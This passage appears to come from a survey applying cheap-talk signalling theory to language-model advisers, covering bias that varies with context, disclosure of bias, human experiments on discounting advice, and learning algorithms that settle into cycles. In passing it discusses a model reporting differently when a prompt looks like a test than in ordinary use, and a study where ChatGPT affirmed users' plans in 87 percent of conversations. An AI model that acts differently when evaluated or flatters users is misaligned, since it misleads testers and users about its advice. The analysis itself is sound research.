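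Real prompts make this harder because they differ in many respects at once. A user can see that they wrote in Portuguese, mentioned their age and put the cheaper option first, but not which of these details affected the answer. A strategic sender adds to the difficulty because it knows its own bias in this context and the user doesn't. The user then has to read each message as a mixture of what senders with different biases would mean by it, much as if they couldn't see the context.

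Language models also respond to things that users can't see, such as a company's instructions to the model. These instructions belong with the state, because the sender knows them and the receiver doesn't. A company that runs a shopping assistant could write instructions that create a bias of 0.2, and a user who had tested the same model elsewhere and found no bias would wrongly expect 0.

Context can matter even if the sender's bias stays the same, because it changes which states are likely. An emergency department sees mostly serious symptoms, while a general health app sees mostly mild ones. Dilmé shows that an uneven distribution of states acts like a bias on the receiver's side, since within any range the receiver's action moves towards the more common states. If this shift is in the same direction as the sender's bias, the two partly cancel out. Suppose the sender has a small constant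 upward bias b. If the probability of a state rises linearly from zero at the bottom of the scale, as a simple model of the emergency department, Dilmé's formula gives a loss of about 0.27b. If it falls linearly to zero at the top, as a simple model of the app, the loss is about 0.33b. The loss from the same AI model would therefore be about a quarter larger for the app's users than for the hospital's.

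### Do models lean differently in different contexts?

Several experiments already described show that changing the prompt can change how a model reports or chooses while the facts stay the same. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told reasoning models how many intervals the equilibrium has, many of the models' messages switched from single numbers to ranges, which a user who had learned to subtract b would have misread. Forced-choice questions can create an apparent preference, the topic affects how consistently a model ranks outcomes, and users' stated opinions shift its answers. Personas are a more deliberate kind of context, but Khan and colleagues' doubts about steering models with prompts suggest that a persona may change a model's bias without producing the bias its author described.

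These results show that a model's behaviour depends on context, but none of the experiments estimated b in more than one context. A tester could do this by offering the model choices between two actions in many states, as in the test for an as-if bias, repeating the test in every context of interest, and fitting a constant and a slope for each context. For example, if the model's ideal action is 0.34 in state 0.30 and 0.66 in state 0.70, the slope is 0.8 and its ideal action equals the state at 0.50. The bias points inward, towards 0.50, and averages zero across the two states.

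The tester should also repeat the test several times within one context. If the estimates of b in three contexts are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 but repeated tests in a single context vary by just as much, the differences may be noise. In that case the model has one bias with a large random error, and users can reduce the error by asking several times. If the estimates differ much more between contexts than within one, asking again in the same context repeats the same bias, and the user would have to change the context.

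If a model's answers depend on whether the prompt looks like a test, the published value of b holds only for prompts that look like tests. Running more of these tests makes the estimate more precise but no more relevant to ordinary use. For example, a model might report θ exactly in tests and θ + 0.2 in ordinary use. Users who relied on the published result would believe its reports and lose up to 0.04, while users who knew its real behaviour would lose almost nothing. Testers can reduce this problem by replaying questions that real users have asked, in their original form, and comparing the answers with those from purpose-built tests. This requires questions whose right answers later became known, so it works better for forecasts and diagnoses than for advice about careers or relationships.

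## Receivers who do not know the sender's bias or misjudge it

A user who relies on a published test result misjudges the model's bias if the model behaves differently in ordinary use. The 1982 cheap talk model excludes this problem by assuming that both sides know the bias, b. Without that assumption, a receiver may know the correct odds of each possible bias, as a shopper might know that half of all sales assistants earn commission, or may have the odds wrong. The sender may also not know its own bias, which is plausible for a language model that nobody has tested. These situations lead to different results, and in some of them the receiver does better by not knowing the bias.

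### Right odds and an unknown bias

Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, studied investors who are unsure whether a financial analyst's incentives match their own. They found that any such doubt makes full revelation impossible. An analyst with aligned incentives can credibly convey unfavourable news under certain conditions, but never favourable news.

For example, suppose every state θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The sender is aligned (b = 0) with probability p and otherwise has a bias of 1. A biased sender wants the highest action it can get in every state, so it always sends the message that leads to that action. The receiver therefore has to discount that message. Only aligned senders send the other messages, so the receiver can believe them.

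Let x be the receiver's action after the top message. An aligned sender reports every state below x exactly and sends the top message in every state above it, because x is then the closest action available. The receiver's best response is the average state behind the top message:

x = [p(1 − x²)/2 + (1 − p)/2] / [p(1 − x) + (1 − p)]

This simplifies to px² − 2x + 1 = 0, which gives

x = (1 − √(1 − p))/p

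If half of all senders are aligned, x is 0.59. The receiver learns states below 0.59 exactly, but no message can raise the receiver's estimate above 0.59, even if the state is 1 and the sender is aligned. If 99 percent of senders are aligned, x is still only 0.91.

Morgan and Stocken also found that ranking systems with a few categories, like those of brokerages, arise as equilibria of their model. Wang, a finance researcher, compared analysts whose employer had underwritten a company's shares with analysts without such a tie. The two groups' recommendations differed only in the "Strong Buy" category, where biased senders would fall in the model.

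### When hiding the bias helps

In this example the receiver would gain from a rule that forced senders to disclose their bias. At p = 1/2 the receiver's loss is 0.057 without disclosure. With it, aligned senders could reveal everything and biased ones nothing, for an average loss of 0.042. But Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, found many cases in which both sides do better without disclosure.

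The clearest cases involve senders who lean in opposite directions. Suppose the sender's bias, b, is equally likely to be 0.25 or −0.25. If the receiver knows that b is 0.25, no information passes. The bias lowers the cutoff between "low" and "high", the receiver lowers both of its responses, and the cutoff falls again, until the "low" range vanishes.

If the receiver doesn't know the direction of the bias, this chain never starts. Senders who lean upwards draw the line at 0.25 and those who lean downwards draw it at 0.75. The receiver responds to the two messages with 0.31 and 0.69, which are equally far from 1/2, so neither type of sender has a reason to move its line further. The receiver's loss falls from 0.083 to 0.048, and the sender's from 0.146 to 0.064.

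Hiding the bias can also help the receiver when all biased senders lean the same way. Suppose that b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.25. One equilibrium has three messages, to which the receiver responds with 0.07, 0.21 and 0.64. The aligned sender divides the states at 0.14 and 0.42. The biased sender never uses the lowest message and divides the states at 0.17, whereas with disclosure it could convey nothing. Hiding the bias raises the receiver's loss from 0 to 0.023 when the sender is aligned but reduces it from 0.083 to 0.052 when the sender is biased, so the average loss falls. Li and Madarász similarly found that hiding the bias allows the more biased sender to communicate more precisely.

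| Possible biases, equally likely | Receiver's loss with disclosure | Receiver's loss if the bias stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.042 | 0.057 |
| 0 or 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| −0.25 or 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.048 |

An aligned sender in the second row has an incentive to prove its alignment, but a biased sender could claim to be aligned just as easily.

Disclosing an expert's bias can also do harm when the expert may have no information. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) models a decision maker who must interpret an expert's silence. If the decision maker knows the expert is biased upward, silence suggests hidden bad news, so the decision maker chooses a low action. This is a mistake when the expert was silent for lack of information. If the decision maker doesn't know the direction of the bias, silence is more neutral and the mistake is smaller. Mandatory disclosure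 therefore hurts the decision maker when the expert's bias is small.

### Aligned advisers who distort their advice

A receiver's uncertainty about the sender's bias can also lead aligned senders to mislead. Chung and Harbaugh's *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* describes a seller who knows which of two products, A or B, is good and recommends one to a customer, who may also buy nothing. Unbiased sellers earn the same from either product, while biased sellers earn more from A.

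Suppose a quarter of sellers are biased and always recommend A. If the others were honest, a recommendation of A would be right 80 percent of the time, and a recommendation of B would always be right. Customers would therefore be more willing to buy B, and an unbiased seller could sell more by recommending B even when A was better. In equilibrium, unbiased sellers do this in a third of the cases where A is better, and each recommendation is right 75 percent of the time. Unbiased sellers then make as many wrong recommendations as biased ones. If half of the sellers are biased, recommendations carry no information unless some sellers dislike lying.

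Reputation can have the same effect when sender and receiver meet repeatedly. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) showed that a sender whose motives the receiver doesn't know gains from building credibility with accurate reports, and showed when the sender benefits from exploiting that credibility. The model assumed that a well-meaning sender tells the truth. Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) dropped this assumption and found that such a sender may lie to protect its reputation for being unbiased.

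In Morris's model the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an adviser receives a signal that is right with probability γ. With probability λ the adviser is good and has the decision maker's preferences. Otherwise the adviser is bad and always wants the highest possible action. With no future to consider, a good adviser reports the signal and a bad one always reports 1. The decision maker then chooses 1 − γ after a report of 0, and after a report of 1 chooses

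(1 − λ + λγ)/(2 − λ)

If λ is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, these actions are 0.10 and 0.63. The second rises with λ, so a better reputation gives a good adviser more influence.

If the same adviser will also advise on a second decision, a good adviser may lie in the first. A first-round report of 0 proves that the adviser is good, since a bad one always reports 1. A report of 1 lowers the adviser's reputation even if it turns out to be right: the probability that the adviser is good falls from 0.5 to 0.47 if the state is 1 and to 0.09 if it is 0. A good adviser who sees a signal of 1 therefore has to choose between helping now and having more influence later. With these numbers, the good adviser will report 0 if the second decision matters more than about 14 times as much as the first.

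If good advisers often report 0 whatever they have seen, a report of 1 does more damage to an adviser's reputation, and eventually even a bad adviser stops gaining from it. Morris proved that if reputation matters enough to the good adviser, the first round has only uninformative equilibria. An adviser's record can still be useful to receivers, because concern for reputation also makes bad advisers less biased, and the first round helps the decision maker tell good advisers from bad ones. Morris found that any of the three effects, including the distortion of good advisers' reports, can be the largest.

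A frozen policy has no incentive to give a worse answer now to gain influence later. But developers care about their models' reputations, and a model could acquire the same distortion in training if raters mark down answers that merely sound partisan. It would then avoid some true statements because people associate them with biased speakers. A reputation for accuracy creates different incentives because it depends on whether the advice turns out to be right.

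Receivers who don't know the sender's bias may stay uncertain however many messages they get. Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, model a sender who receives an endless series of signals about a state that is 0 or 1, each 75 percent accurate, and sends a message after each one. A good sender passes the signals on, and a malevolent one reverses them. If three quarters of the messages are 1, either the state is 1 and the sender is good, or the state is 0 and the sender is malevolent, and more messages won't help the receiver tell which. Suppose two receivers both start out 80 percent sure that the sender is good. One who starts out 50 percent sure that the state is 1 ends up 80 percent sure, and one who starts at 10 percent ends up at 31 percent.

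Cheng and Hsiaw found that letting receivers pay to check the facts doesn't make the sender more informative. If the sender cares about its reputation, communication can get better or worse.

### Wrong odds

So far, receivers have known how common each bias is. Suppose now that the state is high (1) or low (0) with equal probability, and that a share p of senders report it truthfully while the rest always say "high". The receiver chooses an action between 0 and 1, and their loss is the squared distance between the action and the state.

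- A credulous receiver, who believes every message, is wrong when the state is low and the sender is biased. The loss is (1 − p)/2.
- An informed receiver, who knows p, responds to "high" with the probability that the state is high, which is 1/(2 − p). The loss is (1 − p)/(2(2 − p)).
- A receiver who ignores advice always chooses 1/2 and loses 1/4.

At p = 0.4 these losses are 0.30, 0.19 and 0.25, so the credulous receiver would be better off ignoring the advice. This is true whenever fewer than half of senders are honest. An informed receiver always does at least as well as one who ignores advice.

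Most people are neither fully credulous nor fully informed. The next table shows what happens to receivers with different beliefs about the share of honest senders when the true share is 0.4. Each receiver discounts "high" reports correctly given their own belief, and all of them believe a report of "low".

| Believed share of honest senders | Action after "high" | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|
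| 0 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| 0.4 (correct) | 0.63 | 0.188 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.204 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.252 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.300 |

Too much trust can increase a receiver's loss far more than too little. Complete distrust of good news adds 0.0125, and complete trust adds nine times as much. A receiver who doesn't know how common biased senders are can therefore limit this loss by believing only reports that go against the suspected bias. This works here because the direction of the bias is certain, but a language model's bias may point in different directions on different topics.

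The 1982 model's prediction that a receiver who knows the sender's incentives is not fooled on average also fails when the receiver has the wrong odds. It was the model's only prediction that still held with approval rewards and lying costs. At p = 0.4, the credulous receiver's average action is 0.8, although the average state is 0.5.

### How well people discount advice

Chung and Harbaugh tested their model with 80 students, half playing consultants and half playing clients. Each consultant knew which of two projects was better and recommended one. The better project was usually worth $10 to the client, and the other was worth nothing. The client could also choose an alternative worth between $0 and $10, whose value only the client knew. The students played ten rounds under each set of incentives, with a new partner every round, and the results below come from the last five.

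When consultants earned the same from either project, they recommended the worse one about 10 percent of the time, and clients followed 79 percent of the recommendations. In another condition, clients knew that consultants earned twice as much from one project. Consultants then falsely recommended that project 41 percent of the time, and the other project 13 percent of the time. Clients accepted 45 percent of recommendations for the more lucrative project and 77 percent for the other. Clients were too skeptical of recommendations for the more lucrative project. Given how often consultants lied, a client who maximised average earnings would have accepted 68 percent of them.

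In a third condition, each consultant was equally likely to have the unequal incentives or equal ones, and the client didn't know which. Biased consultants falsely recommended the lucrative project 56 percent of the time. Unbiased consultants falsely recommended the other one 51 percent of the time, as the theory predicts. At these rates, either recommendation was right about 65 percent of the time, but clients accepted 52 percent of recommendations for the lucrative project and 72 percent for the other. They expected biased consultants to lie, but apparently didn't expect unbiased ones to lie to avoid looking biased.

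The test had little power to detect that second failure, because Chung and Harbaugh treated each of the four sessions as one observation. Although clients discounted the advice imperfectly, they still got most of its value. They earned $27.42 on average over the whole experiment, compared with $20 if they had ignored the consultants and $30.06 if they had responded optimally to the consultants' actual behaviour.

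Other experiments have found people much worse at discounting. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reviews a study in which participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from better-informed advisers. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount enough to make up for it. Disclosure raised the advisers' earnings and lowered the guessers'. A study with house prices gave the same result.

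Loewenstein and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. Some advisers expect the listener to discount their advice, so they inflate it to compensate, much as a strategic sender does in the 1982 model. Disclosure also seems to make biased advice more acceptable, since people judged misleading advice less unethical if a warning came first. A smaller group of advisers exaggerated less after disclosure because they expected listeners to dismiss obvious exaggeration.

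Disclosure can even make people follow advice they trust less. In another experiment, advisers recommended one of two prize draws, the better of which had more than twice the expected value. Some advisers would get a draw of their own only if the other person chose the worse one. When these advisers gave bad advice, 52 percent of people followed it if they knew nothing of the conflict of interest, and 81 percent if the adviser disclosed it. People who knew of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable implying that the adviser was corrupt. This pressure was much weaker if the disclosure came privately from an outside source, if people could decide away from the adviser, or if they had time to think.

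The clients in Chung and Harbaugh's experiment may have discounted more because they saw the result of every choice. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research suggesting that many rounds of feedback teach people how to react to disclosure, but they doubt that this is practical where bias is hard to spot and people have few chances to learn. Users of language models are often in that position, and many never find out whether a piece of advice was good.

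Evidence from the stock market supports the same conclusion. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, compared analysts' recommendations with trades on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002, using trade size to distinguish institutions from individuals. Only 4.5 percent of recommendations were negative, so an investor who understood the analysts' incentives would have read "hold" as bad news. Large traders sold after a "hold" and showed no unusual buying after a "buy". Small traders bought after a "buy" and did nothing unusual after a "hold", as if they took the words literally.

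Large traders also discounted positive recommendations more if the analyst's firm had underwritten the company's shares, whereas small traders treated the two kinds of analyst alike. The effort of looking up these ties can't fully explain this difference. Analysts at firms that never underwrote anything were easy to identify as independent, and their recommendations were the least inflated, yet small traders didn't respond to them any differently. Traders lost money by following recommendations literally. Trade size is an imperfect guide to who is trading, but it seems unlikely to create such specific differences.

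The evidence so far on AI advisers concerns trust more than discounting. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some did not discuss it. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

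Participants rated the AI adviser as more trustworthy than the human one by 0.92 standard deviations, a large difference. The AI affirmed the participant's plan in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. In both groups, participants who found their adviser more agreeable also found the adviser less manipulative. Yet average donations did not differ by a statistically significant amount, at £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice.

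People may therefore say that they trust an adviser without acting on its advice. Maier and colleagues offer another explanation for the equal donations. The AI and human advisers who named an amount suggested nearly the same one, £36.70 and £35.90 respectively. If the advice was the same, equal donations can't show whether people discounted the AI more or less than a human. A donation also has no right answer, so the study can't show whether discounting would have improved the decision. In the coin-jar experiment, by contrast, errors cost the guessers money.

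### A bias that neither side knows

A language model may have a bias that neither its users nor its developers have discovered. The model can act on this bias without knowing b, because a strategic sender picks the message that leads to the action closest to its ideal action, θ + b, and only needs to know that sum. For example, an adviser that believes 0.55 is the right action will behave the same way whether or not it realises that 0.25 of this is its own bias. If receivers assign the correct probabilities to the possible values of b, the game is the same as when the sender knows its bias and the receiver does not, so the last column of the disclosure table still applies.

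This assumes that the sender correctly predicts how receivers will respond. A sender that thinks it is unbiased may expect people to believe it, in which case it will report 0.55. Its report is honest but contains an error that nobody can see. Suppose the lean is equally likely to be 0.25 or −0.25 and that reports may fall outside the scale. A report of 0.10 must come from a sender that leans downwards, because otherwise the state would be below 0, so the receiver can infer that the state is 0.35. A report of 0.55 could come from state 0.30 or state 0.80, and the receiver's best choice is 0.55. Half of all cases are ambiguous in this way, and the average loss across all cases is 0.031, compared with 0.048 for strategic senders with the same leans in the two-message equilibrium.

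A receiver can subtract the predictable part of a bias but not the unpredictable part. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) states that a predictable bias can't deceive a rational receiver. In an extension of the paper's model, the sender's gain from misleading is random and unknown to the receiver, so it adds noise to the reports. Penalties for false statements reduce this noise and can therefore improve communication. If honest reports lean by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across models, users who know the average can reduce their loss from about 0.0125 to 0.0025. To reduce it further, they need to know about their particular model.

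An adviser that wants the user to make the right choice will correct a mistaken lean once somebody points it out, but an adviser that prefers the higher action will still prefer it. A model with frozen weights can't respond to information about its lean unless that information appears in its prompt or its developers retrain it.

### Publishing the bias

Developers could test their models and publish the results so that users know the bias. This helps users if the model is a frozen policy that reports its view honestly, but it can eventually hurt them if the model is a strategic sender. Suppose again that a model leans by 0.25 in one direction or the other, and that a published test reveals which. With the frozen policy, users can subtract the lean, and their loss falls from 0.031 to zero. With a strategic sender in the two-message equilibrium, their loss at first falls from 0.048 to 0.036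 because they can interpret its existing messages better. Once the sender adapts to what users now know, its messages convey no information and the loss rises to 0.083.

Publication may also change the bias. An earlier version of Chung and Harbaugh's recommendation study cites a model by Inderst and Ottaviani in which salespeople's commissions are lower when firms have to disclose them. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2013) found that advisers who can avoid conflicts of interest do so if they have to disclose them. A developer that must publish its model's bias towards its own products may likewise prefer to remove that bias. This effect is a stronger argument for publication than users' ability to correct for a published bias, since it can occur even if only a few journalists or business customers look at the results.

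A published figure also has to describe the advice that users get. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision to ChatGPT-5.5 directly, it gave the full £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, it suggested an average of £36.70. A tester who used only direct questions would have reported an extreme lean towards giving, and a user who corrected for that lean would have moved the advice in the wrong direction. The researchers conclude that testers have to measure what models do in live exchanges with real users. Such tests are more expensive, and they measure the combined behaviour of the model and the people in the sample, so the results may not hold for other users.

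Even an accurate figure helps users only if they look for it and know how to use it. Small investors treated independent and conflicted analysts alike, which suggests that many users won't. In one study reviewed by Loewenstein and colleagues, people discounted a biased adviser properly only if they received unbiased advice at the same time, both advisers' incentives were public, and the biased advice was clearly biased. A published evaluation that a user reads separately, weeks before asking a question, meets few of these conditions. Its one advantage over a warning from the adviser is that it comes from outside the conversation, so the user is under less pressure to follow the advice.

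## What happens when sender and receiver learn from each other

The equilibria described so far assume that each side already knows the other's strategy. Real advisers and clients have to learn this from experience, and they might reach a poor equilibrium or never settle on one. Economists have recently begun to study this process by having simple learning algorithms play the 1982 game.

### How the algorithms learn

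The two main studies use a form of Q-learning, a basic method of reinforcement learning. The sender keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each message. Each entry estimates the reward from sending that message in that state. The players then repeat four steps, often millions of times:

1. The computer draws a state at random, and the sender looks up the row for that state.
2. The sender picks a message at random, favouring those with higher estimates.
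3. The receiver takes an action a, and the sender gets its reward, −(a − θ − b)².
4. The sender moves the entry for that state and message a small part of the way towards the reward.

For example, suppose that b = 0.1, the state is 0.40 and the sender's table estimates a reward of −0.09 for one message. The sender sends that message and the receiver responds with 0.60. That is 0.10 above the sender's ideal action of 0.50, so the reward is −0.01. If the sender moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward that reward, the estimate becomes −0.082. The sender doesn't need to know b or how the receiver reasons.

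A number called the temperature controls how random the second step is. If two estimates differ by 0.04, the sender picks the message with the higher estimate 1.5 times as often as the other at a temperature of 0.1, and 55 times as often at 0.01. The sender can only learn what a message earns by sending it, so researchers start with a high temperature and lower it as the game goes on, which is called decaying exploration.

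### When both sides learn

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) gave both players such tables. The receiver's table had a row for each message and a column for each action. The state could take six values from 0 to 1, the sender had six messages and the receiver had eleven actions. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of 101 values of b between 0 and 0.5. Play typically settled within a million rounds.

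The players nearly always settled on an equilibrium. At the few values of the bias b where they didn't, neither player could have gained more than about 0.00085 on average by switching to a best response. The sender conveyed information whenever an informative equilibrium existed, and conveyed less as b rose. With only six states, informative equilibria exist up to b = 0.3.

When the bias b was between 0.1 and 0.3, the players reached either the best equilibrium or the second-best one. The sender's preference for the best equilibrium weakens as b rises, and the players dropped to the second-best one once the sender was almost indifferent between the two. Below 0.1, full honesty is an equilibrium because even the smallest possible lie would move the receiver's action too far past the sender's ideal, but the players were fully honest only when b was almost zero.

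Lowering the temperature more slowly brought play closer to the best equilibrium. The main results also held with three or nine states and with other loss functions. The exception was a game where low states were more common than high ones. The receiver then did worse than if it had ignored every message, and the sender did better. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but they suspect the receiver had several equally good actions to choose from.

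### When the receiver always knows the sender's rule

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) let only the sender learn. The receiver knows the sender's current reporting rule in every round and sets its action equal to the average state given the message. Their example is a rental platform, such as Airbnb, that suggests prices to so many hosts that no single host can influence the algorithm. The simulations had 21 states and 21 messages, and the sender chose a message completely at random about once every thousand rounds, however long the game lasted.

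Uninformative play does not last when b = 0. Suppose the sender happens to use one message slightly more often in state 0.20. The receiver's response to it moves a little towards 0.20, so the sender gets a higher payoff from using it in that state and does so more often. Its payoff is lower in distant states, so the sender avoids it there.

Calvano and colleagues prove that if learning settles, it settles on groups of neighbouring states. The middle state is always in a group of its own, and the sizes of adjacent groups differ by at most one. With 21 states, the least informative arrangement has groups of one, two, three and four states on each side of the middle. The receiver's loss is then 0.0018, compared with 0.092 without advice, so the advice achieves 98 percent of the possible gain. The worst of their simulations matched this result, and the guaranteed share of the gain approaches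 100 percent as the number of states grows.

At the researchers' usual settings, the sender didn't end up fully honest, even when it started that way, because exploration makes the receiver cautious. Suppose the sender is honest but sends a random message 10 percent of the time. The receiver shifts its response to every message towards 1/2, so it responds to "0.05" with 0.095 and to "0" with 0.05. A sender in state 0.05 therefore does better by claiming 0. By the time exploration has died down, the sender may be stuck with this exaggeration. When the researchers lowered the exploration temperature very slowly, the sender nearly always became fully honest.

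### Why the reports go round in cycles

Calvano and colleagues prove that learning never settles when the sender's bias b is more than half the distance between neighbouring states. With 21 states, that threshold is 0.025. Play could only settle near an equilibrium, and no equilibrium is stable under this kind of learning.

An equilibrium can be unstable in two ways. If the sender uses a single message for each group of states, some messages are left over. The receiver gets these only when the sender explores at random, which is equally likely in every state, so it responds with the action 1/2. A sender in a state near 1/2 − b wants roughly that action and gains by using a leftover message. If the sender uses several messages for the same group of states, any small difference between those messages grows, as in uninformative play.

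In the simulations, with b at 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used one or more fixed messages for ranges of the highest states. Below those ranges its reports were almost exact, but the message it used for each state kept changing. In each state, the sender learned to use the message of a higher state. The receiver then discounted that message, so the sender in the higher state also switched to a higher state's message. Eventually the message that had belonged to the lowest state was sent only at random. The receiver responded to it with about 1/2, the sender adopted it in middle states, and the process continued.

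Three messages are enough to reproduce the cycle. Let b = 0.1, and let every state between 0 and 1 be equally likely. In each round the sender chooses the best message given the receiver's last responses, and the receiver then responds with the new average state behind each message. The best equilibrium uses two messages, with a cutoff at 0.3 and responses of 0.15 and 0.65. The receiver responds to the third message with 1/2, which is exactly what a sender in state 0.40 wants. Senders in all states from 0.225 to 0.475 switch to the third message, and the old equilibrium is gone. After a few turns, play repeats these six rounds:

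| Round | Cutoffs | Receiver's responses | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.232, 0.482 | 0.116, 0.357, 0.741 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.136, 0.449 | 0.068, 0.293, 0.724 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.080, 0.409 | 0.040, 0.245, 0.704 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.042, 0.374 | 0.021, 0.208, 0.687 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.015, 0.348 | 0.007, 0.181, 0.674 | 0.026 |
| 6 | 0.328 | 0.164, 0.664 (unused message: 0.5) | 0.028 |

The cutoffs fall because the sender always wants a slightly higher action than the receiver's last response, and the receiver keeps adjusting for this. By round 6, no sender uses the lowest message. The receiver treats it as random again, and senders in middle states start using it in the next round.

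The receiver's average loss over the cycle is 0.021, compared with 0.031 in the best equilibrium, and its loss is lower than in that equilibrium even in the worst round. The sender's average loss falls by the same amount, because it still equals the receiver's loss plus b². For most of the cycle the players use three messages, which no equilibrium at b = 0.1 can sustain.

In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, both players also did considerably better than in the best equilibrium. The cycling sender exceeds the theory's maximum number of intervals because play never reaches an equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) describes that maximum as "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed", which is true only in equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues conclude that a platform would do better to leave its advice to such a learning algorithm, even if it could work out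 the best equilibrium itself.

Slower decay of exploration led to full honesty when b was zero but harmed the sender when interests conflicted. Calvano and colleagues don't explain why. A likely reason is that the algorithm learns separately for each state. When a sender in a low state borrows a higher state's message, the receiver's response to that message falls. This hurts the sender in the higher state, but the algorithm doesn't take that into account. If interests are aligned, a longer search finds improvements that help both players. If they conflict, it also finds more of these exaggerations, which hurt both players by making the messages less precise. A designer who doesn't know whether interests conflict therefore can't assume that the slowest decay is best.

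### What an unused message means

Both studies use Q-learning and the same payoffs, but play converges to an equilibrium in one, while no equilibrium is stable in the other. One receiver learns and the other already knows the sender's rule, but this doesn't fully explain the different results, because Calvano and colleagues extend their proofs to a receiver that learns, provided it learns faster than the sender.

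The receiver's response to a message the sender has stopped using probably matters more. In the three-message example, the cycle continues only because the receiver responds to the abandoned message with 1/2. If it kept its last response, 0.007, no sender would want to use the message again, and play would converge to the two-message equilibrium.

In Condorelli and Furlan's study, the sender experiments only through the temperature, so it mostly tries messages that lower its payoff only slightly. Suppose the receiver in the example responds to an abandoned message with 0.05. The sender loses nothing by sending this message in state 0, because 0.05 and 0.15 are equally far from its ideal action of 0.10, but it loses a great deal by sending it in state 0.40. The message therefore nearly always comes from a low state, and the receiver learns to respond with a low action. Condorelli and Furlan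 report that their receiver responded to superfluous messages in a way that gave the sender no reason to use them.

In the study by Calvano and colleagues, the sender occasionally sends random messages, equally often in every state. Their proof requires these messages to outnumber the sender's other experiments. Neither study tested whether this explains the different results, though adding such messages to Condorelli and Furlan's sender would test it.

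*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, by Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), supports this explanation. In its model, both players repeatedly choose a best response to the other's last strategy, and they agree on an order for the messages, so a higher message never indicates a lower state. If the sender doesn't use a message, the receiver treats it as coming from the state at the boundary between the messages above and below it. With enough messages, and under a condition that the uniform case meets, play converges to the most informative equilibrium from any starting point. At b = 0.05, it always reaches the three ranges with cutoffs at 0.133 and 0.467.

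This rule about unused messages also eliminates uninformative play. If every sender sends the middle one of three messages, the receiver responds to the low message with 0 and to the high one with 1. Senders in very low and very high states then prefer those messages to the middle one. A sender with an upward bias ends up using only the highest messages, and the receiver responds to any unused lower message with 0. An equilibrium therefore survives only if a sender in the lowest state would not gain by proving its state. Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed this test for choosing among equilibria.

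| Study | Who adapts | Response to an unused message | Result with a conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorelli and Furlan | Both, from rewards | Whatever the receiver last learned | An equilibrium, often the best one |
| Calvano and colleagues | Sender from rewards, receiver at once | 1/2 | Cycles that beat the best equilibrium |
| Gordon and colleagues | Both, by best responses | The boundary between neighbouring messages | The most informative equilibrium |

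In *Converging Better Response Dynamics in Sender-Receiver Games*, Sémirat and Forges (2025) start from full honesty and let senders in one state at a time switch to a message that gets them a better response. The receiver then adjusts. Suppose there are six evenly spaced states from 0 to 1 and the sender's bias b is 0.15. A sender in state 0 wants 0.15, so it claims 0.20. The receiver now responds to "0.20" with 0.10, so a sender in state 0.20 claims 0.40, and so on. Sémirat and Forges prove that this process always ends in the same grouping of states, whatever the order of the moves, and that no equilibrium has more groups. In the discrete version of the uniform case, this grouping is the best equilibrium for both sender and receiver.

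Evolutionary models replace learning with selection, so strategies with higher payoffs spread. Condorelli and Furlan cite a 1993 result by Blume, Kim and Sobel that if an evolutionarily stable equilibrium exists, it is the most informative one. Huttegger (2007) found that partial communication can evolve in simple signalling games but that random drift can undo it, whereas perfect communication withstands drift.

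There is less evidence on neural networks. According to Condorelli and Furlan, most studies have given the networks a common interest and found that they learn to communicate, while studies with conflicting interests have had mostly negative results. The main exception is a 2021 study by Noukhovitch and colleagues, whose networks played a version of the game on a circle and communicated even when the sender was biased. Nobody has worked out the equilibria of that game, so it is unclear whether the networks conveyed more or less information than the theory predicts.

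*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* notes that training that ends in a useless code has converged to the wrong equilibrium, so a better training algorithm won't help. It recommends a device for selecting a better equilibrium. In all three studies in the table, the learning process itself moves players away from uninformative play, at least when the conflict is small. But these processes are much simpler than neural network training, and two of them rely on rules for interpreting unused messages that a network would have to learn.

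Experiments with people don't settle the matter. Condorelli and Furlan point out that people usually convey more information than the best equilibrium allows, while their own algorithms don't. Calvano's cycling sender also conveys more, but people might do so because they dislike lying. Calvano and colleagues are considering experiments to see whether people notice a changing code and adapt to it.

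### Updates that come in rounds

Developers retrain a language model only from time to time. Between releases its policy is fixed, and users can learn to correct for its tendencies. Calvano and colleagues' assumption that the receiver learns faster than the sender is closer to this situation than Condorelli and Furlan's design, in which both players learn all the time.

We can also read the six rounds in the table as six releases. Before each one, the developer trains the model, which has a bias of 0.1, to get the best results from users as they currently respond. Users at first interpret the new version's messages in the old way and adapt later. Their average loss is 0.024 just after a release and 0.021 once they have adapted. Both are lower than the equilibrium loss of 0.031, so users benefit from the cycle even if they are always one release behind.

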